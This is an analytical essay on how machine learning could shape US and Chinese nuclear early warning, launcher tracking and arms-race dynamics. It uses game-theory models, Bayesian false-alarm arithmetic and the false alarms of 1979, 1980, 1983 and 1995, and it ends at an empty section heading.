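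Chinese researchers worry about cyberattacks as well as surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes Chinese writings on cyberattacks that could use AI to search for weaknesses in the computers that control nuclear forces. An attacker who disabled those computers would not need to find the launchers.

Some Chinese researchers are more optimistic. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they do not trust each other. The report said the dangers could be managed, for example by hardening missile silos against attack. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgment.

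Ding and Jiang similarly argue that China should improve its early warning and command systems to give leaders more time and reduce mistakes, but they treat similar improvements in the United States as a threat. The two countries' different positions partly justify this, since better warning protects a small force that might not survive a first strike, while a country with a larger force and missile defenses can use better sensors to support an attack. But US planners could also say that they want AI only to gain time and avoid mistakes, and Chinese planners would have no way to check.

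### Sizing the force against the main adversary

Zhang, who studies China's nuclear program, argues that Chinese leaders have always sized their nuclear force against the country they considered their main adversary. In 1965, when China faced both superpowers, it approved a plan for four types of missile in eight years. The DF-2A was for targets in the Soviet Far East and US bases in South Korea and Taiwan. The DF-3 could reach Soviet cities and US bases in Japan and the Philippines. The DF-4 was for Moscow and the US bomber base on Guam, and only the DF-5 was for the continental United States.

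After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became China's main threat. China rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before testing it, and the military proposed short-range nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. By the 1980s, Chinese leaders believed they could retaliate against Soviet cities and that this was enough. China stopped enlarging its force and producing material for warheads, although it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then almost an ally.

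According to Zhang, Beijing came to regard the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and a force built to deter Moscow was no longer adequate. As late as 2019, fewer than half of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could reach the continental United States, and US counterforce weapons and missile defenses threatened even those. Zhang concludes that the size of China's buildup will depend heavily on which of these capabilities the United States develops.

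AI probably had little to do with the original decision. Zhang dates the plan for the larger force to 2015 and 2016, and the Pentagon didn't start Project Maven, its best-known program for recognizing objects in images, until 2017. Fear of AI also does little to explain why China built silos in the desert, since an attacker can find them without it. It would better explain future investment in mobile launchers, decoys and quieter submarines, because these depend on hiding.

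Zhang's theory explains why estimates of US AI matter in Beijing. If leaders want a reliable ability to retaliate, the number of missiles they need depends on how many they expect to lose. Suppose they want 50 missiles to survive an attack. If they expect to lose half their force, they need 100, but if they expect better US tracking to raise losses to 90 percent, they need 500. An exaggerated estimate of what AI can do could therefore greatly increase the size of the force, if leaders believe it.

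Other specialists doubt that China's motives are mainly defensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says experts disagree over whether China is responding to new US military threats or trying to change the international order in its favor. Some US officials and analysts think that China wants parity with the United States or wants to use nuclear threats against its neighbors. The halt in the 1980s is good evidence that Chinese leaders once had an idea of how much was enough, but weak evidence that they would stop again, because China was much poorer then and had better relations with Washington.

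### What Americans say about Chinese AI

US statements about Chinese AI mostly concern finding and attacking conventional forces. In its 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon discusses AI for wargames and for finding weak points in US forces. It also estimates that China can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds, which does concern nuclear warning, but it does not attribute that speed to AI. The Academy researchers also give a figure of 90 seconds, but for the time the United States would need to make a nuclear decision.

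Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, warned at a defense conference in December 2026 that China had built its own version of the Joint Fires Network, a US system that connects sensors to weapons. He said that in the past year China had integrated AI into that network "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that analysts usually discuss such a network as a way to guide Chinese missiles toward US aircraft carriers. AI could sort the incoming data, identify targets and choose a weapon for each.

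Rounds then said that the possibility of mutual nuclear destruction had kept the peace for 70 years, and warned that AI in this targeting network could make war come much more quickly. His concern is reasonable if a conventional war could lead to a nuclear one, but it is not evidence that China uses AI to identify a nuclear attack or to find US nuclear weapons.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told the same audience that he was surprised by China's test of what the United States believes was a space-based missile interceptor. Such a weapon would matter a great deal to nuclear planners because it might stop US missiles, but his remark was not about AI.

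Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, told the Times that the US lead in advanced chips adds to Beijing's concern. Rounds was struck instead by China's speed, but both could be right, since a country can catch up quickly while remaining behind. Yuan judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap.

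The chips that either military seeks are a poor guide to how it uses AI. Stanciuc mentions a US commission's finding in November 2026 that China's military was seeking the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading US designer. The same chips can train software to recognize a ship, a missile launch or spoken Chinese. A shortage could slow the training of large models, but a small classifier for infrared images needs far less computing power, so export controls would probably do little to keep AI out of China's warning system.

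Some outside evidence does concern nuclear forces. Saalman writes that Chinese radars and early warning platforms probably use AI to help commanders assess situations and make decisions. Yuan quotes a study that describes Chinese sensors in the oceans and in space, eventually meant to track US submarines around the world. Both claims are more relevant to nuclear planners than anything Rounds said. But Saalman relies partly on technical, media and industry reports because China publishes so little, and the goal of tracking submarines doesn't show that China can do it.

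### From published writing to policy

The Chinese studies are better evidence of what the researchers expect than of what either government is doing or will do. Even if the 90-second claim is wrong about the United States, two researchers at an influential military institute considered it credible enough to publish, but that doesn't establish that Xi Jinping or the generals responsible for nuclear forces agree.

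The Times review also cannot measure how common the fear is throughout China's military. Officers who regard the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as a minor problem have less reason to write about it. Researchers may also avoid conclusions that would displease their superiors. Emphasizing US aggression is politically safe in China, but an article about serious weaknesses in China's own warning system could reveal secrets or embarrass the people who built it.

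Official documents carry more authority but contain less detail. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is developing, without explaining how AI would contribute. The military's newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, has for years assured readers that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that this assurance may no longer hold. According to Noude, Xi chaired a meeting on military uses of AI in July 2026, which shows interest at the top but not what he decided about nuclear warning.

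Purchasing records are usually better evidence of a program than articles, because someone has to specify what the military wants and find money for it. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters review of two years of Chinese patents, research papers and tenders (invitations to bid on a contract). Reuters found that the military and its affiliates were developing AI to analyze satellite and drone images quickly, which supports the American concern about Chinese targeting. But a tender shows only what the military asked for. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs.

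Saalman's survey found that the United States publishes much more about AI and nuclear weapons than China does. Chinese researchers can collect dozens of US speeches, budget documents and news reports, including descriptions of experiments that may never lead to a working system, so they could overestimate US progress. American analysts have far fewer Chinese documents and may fill the gaps with guesses, so they could either overestimate or underestimate China's progress.

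### Funding and mirror images

Authors and officials on both sides can benefit from describing a serious threat. Ding and Jiang wrote their article with a Shanghai government grant for research on AI in US nuclear forces, and concluding that the subject hardly mattered would have made a second grant harder to justify. They also recommend that China invest in chips, algorithms, warning systems and military AI. At the December conference, Horacio Rozanski, who heads Booz Allen, a defense contractor that specializes in AI, emphasized the importance of AI and advanced chips to targeting networks.

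These incentives are a reason to check the claims rather than dismiss them. Ding and Jiang's grant does not make the Reuters report on the search for hidden missiles any less relevant. Rounds's warning is harder to check because he gave no figures or examples. He may have seen classified evidence, but he also helps oversee the US military programs that would benefit if Congress took the warning seriously. US intelligence has overestimated China before, as in its 1984 projection of China's warheads.

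Each side may also assume that the other wants what it wants. Saalman finds that Chinese technical journals cover US advances in AI while Chinese developers pursue similar capabilities. In Yuan's survey, Chinese analysts expect other nuclear powers to use AI in early warning, command and decision-making, and China's military is interested in AI for the same three purposes. Rounds described the Chinese network by comparing it to an American one. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a Chinese study of US military strategy, Liu and Li (2024) predict that US adoption of AI will push other countries to make similar changes.

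Such assumptions can be correct, because engineers in both countries face many of the same problems and read the same research. Scholars in the two countries also draw on each other's work. Yuan cites both a CNAS report and an article from the People's Liberation Army Daily for the claim that AI in nuclear command systems could affect stability. Ding and Jiang cite American scholars on the danger that AI poses to retaliatory forces, and American scholars can then cite Ding and Jiang as evidence of Chinese fear, so the agreement between the two sides is less independent than it appears.

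The assumption is most likely to mislead where the two countries' needs differ. The United States has more to gain than China from software that searches for mobile launchers, because China has many of them and the United States has none for its intercontinental missiles. Faster and more reliable warning would help China more, because a first strike could destroy a larger share of its usable force. Chinese researchers have identified the American use that threatens China most, even if they exaggerate how well it works. In public, US officials have talked mostly about Chinese targeting networks that resemble their own, and have said almost nothing about the software in China's warning system.

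## Why expecting adoption leads to adoption

China and the United States would each have reasons to use machine learning in warning and surveillance even if neither knew the other's plans. Those reasons are stronger when a government expects its opponent to adopt the technology, because it then has more to lose by going without it. Its own preparations then give the opponent the same reason to adopt.

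### Separate reasons in Beijing and Washington

China's main reason to adopt AI for early warning is its fear that a US attack would destroy its missiles, especially those in easily located silos, before it could fire them. Software that rejected false tracks sooner would give Chinese leaders more time to decide. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. If China intends to launch on warning, the quality of its warning matters as much as the size of its force.

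The United States needs warning less to preserve its ability to retaliate, because its submarines at sea would survive an attack. It wants better warning and tracking because there is more to watch and some of it is harder to track. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), US concern about China's buildup helped block an extension of New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026. In July, China test-fired a missile into the Pacific for only the third time, after tests in the 1980s and 2024. Hypersonic gliders are harder to track than ballistic missiles. Golden Dome, the missile defense program that President Donald Trump announced in January 2025, would also need tracks accurate enough to guide interceptors.

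Washington has another reason to look for Chinese launchers, since a missile destroyed on the ground cannot hit an American city. As Agahi points out, the United States is also modernizing its nuclear command systems, which makes it more urgent to decide where to use AI.

None of these reasons depends on the other side's use of AI. China would want fast warning even if no American program used AI, and the United States would want to track gliders whether or not China used AI to steer them. Expecting the other side to adopt AI therefore explains only part of each country's adoption. It matters most when each country decides how quickly to adopt AI, how much unreliability to accept, and whether to search for the other side's nuclear forces.

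### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how two states that want only to be safe can end up threatening each other, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but a British navy strong enough to protect the country's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

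In the same way, the United States might build better sensors to limit the damage from a Chinese attack. China would see the sensors as a threat to its ability to retaliate, so it would build more missiles and prepare to launch them faster. That larger, faster force would give the United States a reason to build even better sensors. Both governments could be acting defensively at every step. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) explains that this logic underlies Jervis's "spiral model", in which states seeking only security drive each other to compete.

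The dilemma is worse when leaders do not realize that their own precautions look threatening. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. US officials who regard the tracking of Chinese launchers as a precaution could likewise take Chinese alarm as a sign of aggressive intent, and Chinese officials could take American complaints about silos the same way.

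Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake of treating an aggressor as a state with limited grievances. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma and made this mistake with Hitler. The theory explains how fear could have produced China's buildup, but it doesn't show that fear actually did.

The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot distinguish offensive preparations from defensive ones. Jervis considers it most dangerous when both conditions hold, and he compares that situation to Europe before the First World War. If defenders have the advantage, both sides can be reasonably secure even when their intentions are unclear. The United States and China are probably closer to this milder case, because hiding part of a nuclear force is still easier than destroying nearly all of it. If tracking improved enough to reverse this,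 they would move toward the most dangerous case.

### Better warning and better tracking

Jervis classifies warning systems as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. They may even benefit an opponent. If machine learning made China less likely to mistake a wildfire or a space launch for an attack, Americans would be safer too, and China would likewise benefit from fewer false alarms in the United States.

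A state can use better warning in different ways. China could use the extra minutes to check an alert, or it could fire sooner on less evidence. The software might be the same in both cases, with different procedures for using it.

Sensors that warn of missiles can also help shoot them down. Jervis argues that protecting cities, which is defensive in ordinary war, becomes offensive under nuclear deterrence, because each side's safety depends on being able to retaliate against the other's cities. The new US satellites in low orbit might therefore reassure China as part of a warning system but threaten it as part of Golden Dome. China cannot easily separate the two roles, because the same satellites could perform both.

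Software for locating nuclear forces is more plainly threatening because it helps an attacker choose targets. Jervis's closest example is the search for missile submarines. A state content with deterrence could give up the search to show that it did not want to disarm its opponent. But he says it might continue anyway, either to learn what an opponent could do so that it can protect its own submarines, or to find the ordinary submarines that attack shipping.

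Similar reasons apply on land. Chinese engineers who want to hide launchers have to train classifiers to find them so that they can test their disguises. US forces in the Pacific need to find the mobile launchers of conventional missiles that threaten their ships and bases. Both kinds of work produce software that could help find nuclear launchers. Jervis adds that a state that knows it would never exploit such an ability is likely to assume its opponent knows this too.

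### The adoption game

A simple game shows when expectations are enough to cause adoption. Suppose each government must choose between restraint and adopting AI in a way that alarms the other, without knowing the other's choice. For the United States, adoption might mean using AI to track Chinese launchers. For China, it might mean relying on AI to launch quickly. The numbers are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

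| This government's choice | The other government shows restraint | The other government adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Adoption | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome because both governments avoid the cost, the software errors and the other's alarm. Restraint alone is the worst.

Let *p* be the chance that the other government shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and adoption is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 3.2 and adoption 2.8. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and adoption 2.6. A government could therefore prefer mutual restraint, think that the other side would probably show restraint, and still adopt.

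Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Each government has reason to do what it expects the other to do, so if both expect adoption, both adopt, and the same is true of restraint.

If adopting alone yields 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Adoption then yields 3*p* + 2 on average, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would adopt, to get 5 instead of 4. Both governments end up with 2, although both would prefer 4. Trust cannot solve this in a single round, but Jervis notes that restraint can become worthwhile again if the game repeats indefinitely, because a government that adopts today may lose the other's cooperation later. This works only if the other government can detect the adoption.

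The two governments may also have different payoffs. If adopting alone is worth 5 to Washington but only 3 to Beijing, Washington will adopt whatever Beijing does. Beijing can foresee this and will adopt too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. Even if Washington's payoff is actually 3, Beijing will adopt if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the payoff is 5.

Officials can also bias the choice by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, and it favored building, but it left out the case in which neither built. If the table likewise leaves out the outcome in which neither side adopts, which has a value of 4, adoption always looks best.

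### The facts that decide between the two games

Whether adopting alone is worth 3 or 5 depends largely on whether better tracking would let one side destroy nearly all of the other's nuclear force. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI able to match people at most intellectual work would not make such a disarming strike reliable. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons.

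If Fearon is right, the advantage of adopting alone is probably modest. It shrinks further if the other side can respond with cheap disguises within a year or two, or if the software makes serious mistakes. It grows if missile defenses could stop most of the surviving missiles, or if a government would be satisfied with destroying only part of the force.

Karl Mueller argues in another paper in the collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can really do. An exaggerated report about tracking could persuade a government that it was in a prisoner's dilemma when it was really in a stag hunt. The Chinese studies that Stanciuc describes could have this effect if the people who plan China's nuclear forces read them.

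### How a small doubt can spread

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) analyzes what happens when two governments are unsure which of these games they are playing. The payoffs above fit its model. Each government's estimate of the advantage of adopting alone may be slightly wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, both governments always adopt, even if the estimates are very accurate and the game is really a stag hunt.

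A government whose estimate clearly indicates a prisoner's dilemma will adopt. Suppose another government's estimate is just reassuring enough to indicate a stag hunt. It thinks there is an even chance that its opponent's estimate is less reassuring, in which case the opponent will adopt. The chance that the opponent holds back is therefore at most one-half, below the required two-thirds, so this government adopts too. A government with a slightly more reassuring estimate then faces the same problem. In the simplest version of the model, with these payoffs, each round of reasoning extends adoption by one-third of the margin of error, and the process never stops.

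No real government follows this chain of reasoning to its end. Acharya and Ramsay present it as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts perceive them. They acknowledge that the model does not show when its assumptions hold. They think the model fits the period before the First World War, when states were unsure what new military technology could do, better than the period before the Second World War, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Uncertainty about AI resembles the uncertainty before the First World War, at least if neither China nor the United States is set on aggression.

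Promises by one side do not help in this model. A government that planned to adopt would still want the other to hold back, so it would make the same promise as an honest one. Acharya and Ramsay also rule out useful talks in which each side can send one of two messages, but only when the payoff from adopting alone is close to the payoff from mutual restraint. Here the gap would have to be less than two-sevenths of a point. It is a full point in the example, so their proof does not rule out useful talks.

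Restraint can survive in the model if it becomes less risky. Suppose each side protects its forces so well that being the only one to show restraint is worth 1.5 instead of 0. The confidence each side needs in the other's restraint then falls from two-thirds to one-third. An even chance is now enough, so the chain of doubt need not start. Jervis reaches the same conclusion without mathematics, arguing that states that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. For China, tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines could therefore make restraint easier as well as improve deterrence.

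### Why software makes reassurance hard

In a stag hunt, inspection can solve much of the problem, because each side is willing to hold back if it can confirm that the other is too. Inspection is easiest when the weapons are large and slow to build. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 while Germany launched 17. Each country could count the other's ships and had years of notice before a new one entered service.

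Nobody can count classifiers from satellite photographs. A photograph may show the size of a Chinese radar and the direction it faces, but not how strong a signal must be to trigger an alert. Horowitz notes that the degree of autonomy in a military system is "not directly observable".

Software can also change faster than inspectors can check it. Operators might make a warning system more sensitive by changing one number, or replace the whole program overnight. In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI to cut the time needed to convert some civilian systems to military use from months to hours.

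Much of the software also has conventional uses. AI Frontiers describes how US drones in the 2026 war with Iran circled to find hidden missiles and drones and destroy them before the Iranians could fire. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets of all kinds in the first four weeks. Engineers could retrain software from such a campaign to recognize Chinese launchers. American commanders are unlikely to give up a tool that protects their troops just because it might also find nuclear missiles.

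Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are so similar and so widespread that checking compliance would expose other secrets. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. But to confirm that a US classifier does not search for nuclear launchers, Chinese inspectors would have to study its training data or test it on their own images. They would then learn what it fails to recognize and could design disguises to exploit those failures. The program they inspected might also differ from the one in use.

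The hardware is easier to observe. Software needs frequent images to follow a launcher, and other countries can count many of the satellites and drones that would collect them. China can therefore estimate an upper limit on US tracking even if it knows nothing about the software. Vaynman and Volpe also point out that governments can choose to make military technology easier to recognize. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still launched from above ground. Governments could run nuclear warning software on separate computers, but this would show an inspector only where the software ran, not what it did.

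Public assurances do little to change these expectations. Mueller writes that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences pay attention to whatever fits their existing suspicions. When a government's words and actions conflict, its actions usually count for more. A US promise not to track Chinese nuclear forces would therefore carry little weight while the United States was adding hundreds of satellites. Countries have seriously misjudged their rivals' forces even when the weapons were large and visible. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers and then in missiles, though it led in neither.

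### Reasons for restraint within governments

In the game, each government is a single player looking for an advantage. In practice, military organizations have to operate whatever they buy, and Horowitz thinks many alarming forecasts don't account for how these organizations behave. Above all, armed forces want systems that work. They test new equipment heavily, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its use in critical US systems. Officers also have strong reason to be careful because an accidental nuclear launch would be disastrous.

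Armed forces can even be too cautious about adopting new technology. Horowitz writes that leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles after better breech-loading ones had become reliable, which probably hurt their army's performance. More recently, soldiers who call in air support said in a survey that they preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones with identical capabilities.

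Political leaders also want to keep control. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear role. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. In China, according to AI Frontiers, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order the use of nuclear weapons. Having concentrated so much power in himself, he has little reason to give that decision to a machine.

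AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. It adds that conventional forces need AI to find and strike moving targets quickly, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance.

These are strong reasons to doubt that either government will automate the decision to launch, but they are less persuasive about warning and tracking. A leader who would never let a machine fire a missile might welcome one that gave a clearer alert, because it would leave more time to decide. The Chinese requests are weak evidence about secret nuclear programs, and a project to classify infrared images might not count as a nuclear decision. Planners can choose silos and cities as targets in advance, but not mobile launchers.

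Concerns about reliability will also restrain adoption less as AI improves. Even a cautious military should adopt a program that clearly makes fewer mistakes than its current one. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest before AI becomes that reliable, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious flaws.

In the game, concern about errors lowers both payoffs for adoption. If each falls by half a point, the confidence a country needs in the other's restraint to choose restraint itself drops from two-thirds to one-half in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, adoption is still the better choice after the same reduction. The payoffs would have to fall by more than a full point before restraint could be better.

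### What second-strike confidence predicts for China

Horowitz argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident of their second-strike capability. A government that knows it can retaliate gains little from software that is faster but less reliable. He suggests this may be one reason senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. States that feel more vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons would also fit this argument, because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States and it may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

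Horowitz's argument implies that China should be more willing than the United States to accept risky uses of AI, because its force is smaller and its submarines are less dependable, but less willing than North Korea. Horowitz does not apply the argument to China directly. China has strong conventional forces and a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so it probably feels less pressure than Russia to rely on nuclear weapons early.

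By this argument, China should grow more confident as it adds silos, mobile launchers and better submarines, and risky automation should become less attractive. Horowitz mentions in a note that larger arsenals or more sophisticated delivery systems could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. The buildup that worries Washington could therefore make China more cautious about automation. Better US tracking would have the opposite effect. So would exaggerated Chinese beliefs about that tracking, because the effect depends on how secure Chinese leaders feel.

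China's political system makes the prediction less certain. Horowitz suggests that authoritarian leaders may distrust their own officers and use AI to reduce the number of people who could disobey an order. He thinks Leninist states such as China may be especially prone to this kind of centralization. AI Frontiers concludes that the same desire for control will lead Chinese leaders to keep machines away from nuclear decisions. Both could be right, since Xi might reserve the launch decision for himself while using software to replace some of the officers who assess warnings.

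Outsiders would find this hard to test because they would need to know what China's warning software does and how much its commanders rely on it. A change in procedure would be better evidence than China's use of machine learning to remove false tracks, which would be inconclusive because even a confident state might want that. Such a change could be fewer people checking an alert, or an order to prepare missiles before radar had confirmed an attack.

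If Horowitz is right, US tracking carries a risk that the game leaves out. It could make China less confident that its missiles would survive, which could lead China to rely on hasty and less reliable warnings when deciding whether to fire at the United States.

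## False alarms and how people judge them

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system can produce far more false alarms than real ones. The people on duty have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Machine learning affects which alarms they see and how readily they believe them.

### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

The base rate of attacks is how common they are among all ambiguous events, not just those that set off an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million ambiguous events, such as unexplained bright points in infrared images, is a missile attack. Suppose also that a detector reports 99.9 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events. Out of a billion events, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector reports 999 of them. It also reports about a million harmless events, so only about 0.1 percent of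 its alarms are real.

Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation. Let *a* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the share of attacks that set off the detector, and *f* the share of harmless events that do. The chance that an alarm is real is then *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)). An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*f*, which is 999 in this example. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

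Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 percent would hardly change this result. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would give an alarm about a 1 percent chance of being real, and cutting it to one in a million would raise that chance to 50 percent. A claim that a classifier is "99.9 percent accurate" is therefore a poor guide to whether to believe its alarms.

One in a million may even be too high a base rate. If 3,000 of the potential missile incidents that US personnel track each month were ambiguous, that rate would mean a nuclear attack about every 28 years. Infrared satellites have operated for more than 50 years without detecting one. With that many ambiguous incidents, the detector in the example would raise about three false alarms a month.

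### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose a second sensor with the same error rates checks every event the first reports. If their errors are independent, the second sensor confirms 998 of the 999 detected attacks but only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. An alarm from both sensors is then about 50 percent likely to be real. This is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology, the US practice of checking one kind of sensor against another.

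If the second sensor instead repeats 10 percent of the first one's errors, it confirms about 101,000 of the million false alarms. An alarm from both sensors then has about a 1 percent chance of being real. With 3,000 ambiguous events a month, the two sensors would agree on a false attack three or four times a year, compared with about once every 28 years if their errors were independent.

An attack is more likely in a crisis than in peacetime, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. If one ambiguous event in 10,000 is an attack, an alarm from a single sensor has about a 9 percent chance of being real. The table compares what the same evidence implies in peacetime and in a crisis.

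| Sensors reporting an attack | Chance the alarm is real in peacetime (one event in a million is an attack) | Chance the alarm is real in a crisis (one event in 10,000 is an attack) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 percent | 9 percent |
| Two that share 10 percent of their errors | 1 percent | 50 percent |
| Two with independent errors | 50 percent | 99 percent |

In a crisis, two independent alarms would be just enough for a leader who required 99 percent certainty of an attack. But if the sensors shared a tenth of their errors, the chance of a real attack would be only 50 percent, while a leader who assumed the sensors were independent would still put it at about 99 percent.

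Nobody can measure the base rate during a crisis, so leaders have to estimate it from intelligence and their own judgment of the opponent. A leader who thought that one event in 100 was an attack would calculate that a single alarm was 91 percent likely to be real. The sensor would be no more reliable than in peacetime, so most of the added confidence would come from the leader's estimate.

A second sensor that detects nothing can be just as informative. If a radar would detect 99.9 percent of attacks and it finds no missiles, the chance of an attack falls about a thousandfold. In the peacetime example, this offsets the satellite alarm and returns the chance to about one in a million. But the lack of a radar detection is evidence only once any missiles would have risen above the radar's horizon.

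### How sensors come to share errors

Even infrared satellites and radars can share errors if they rely on the same software or the same mistaken intelligence. People can also create a shared error, since a radar crew that already knows about a satellite alarm may interpret a faint echo as confirmation. Asking the crew to judge the echo before telling them about the alarm would keep the two assessments more independent, but it could delay a response to a real attack.

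Engineers would struggle to prove that two sensors were independent. In the peacetime example, the first sensor raises about 36 false alarms a year. If the second repeated none of them in a year, engineers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it repeats fewer than about 8 percent of the first's false alarms. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1 percent would take decades, and engineers would probably replace the software long before then. Tests with simulated faults could provide evidence sooner, but only about the faults engineers thought to simulate.

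### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training simulation that had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and concluded within minutes that the attack was not real, but fighter planes had already taken off.

On June 3, 1980, displays at US command posts again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed from one command post to another. A failed computer chip in communications equipment had inserted wrong digits into the messages. Bomber crews had already started their engines by the time officers found that the warning sensors had detected no attack. The fault recurred three days later.

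In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported five missile launches from the United States. Its sensors had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars later found no missiles.

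On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from Norway on a path that at first resembled a US submarine-launched missile's. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, but the radar crews had not received the message. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

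Horowitz calls the 1983 alarm the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly causing nuclear war, and argues that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate how much depended on Petrov, because his superiors would still have had to act, and the radars would not have confirmed an attack. But his decision meant that no one more senior had to judge the alarm under pressure.

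All four alarms ended safely, but four cases are too few to show that people can reliably catch such errors. If people had a 20 percent chance of missing each one, they would still have a 41 percent chance of catching all four.

### Whether machine learning would have helped

The 1983 false alarm is the one that AI might most plausibly have prevented. A classifier trained on recordings of sunlit clouds might have learned to reject their reflections. But the satellites were new, so engineers had few recordings from their orbits, and an unfamiliar reflection might have fooled the classifier as well. The five detections would also have been much weaker evidence of an attack than five independent ones, because they had the same cause.

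Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he thought a government would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That reasoning would have been hard for a classifier to learn. Software that scores each bright point separately does not account for the size of the attack. Developers could program it to do so, but they would have to guess how a real attack would begin.

Machine learning could have made the 1979 false alarm worse, because a classifier trained on simulated attacks might have classified this simulation as a real attack with high confidence. Labels showing the source of each piece of data would have been more useful, and they do not require machine learning.

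The 1980 fault occurred after the sensor stage, so a better missile classifier would have made no difference. Software that looks for unusual patterns might have detected the changing numbers, but a simple check that the messages arrived unaltered could also have caught the error.

In 1995 the sensors correctly detected a large rocket. Faster trajectory analysis might have shown sooner that it was no threat, although conventional software can do that too. A classifier that identified rocket types could also have mistaken the research rocket for a missile, because it resembled one early in its flight. The most useful information was in Norway's notice, which the radar crews never received.

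None of the systems in these cases used machine learning, but the cases suggest that it would mainly prevent false alarms caused by misleading scenes. It would do less to prevent those caused by faulty equipment, misplaced test data or missing messages. According to Horowitz, machine learning could also remove the protection that Petrov provided, because governments that trusted the software might reduce the number of watch officers, or the officers might stop questioning its results.

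### Deceiving a warning system

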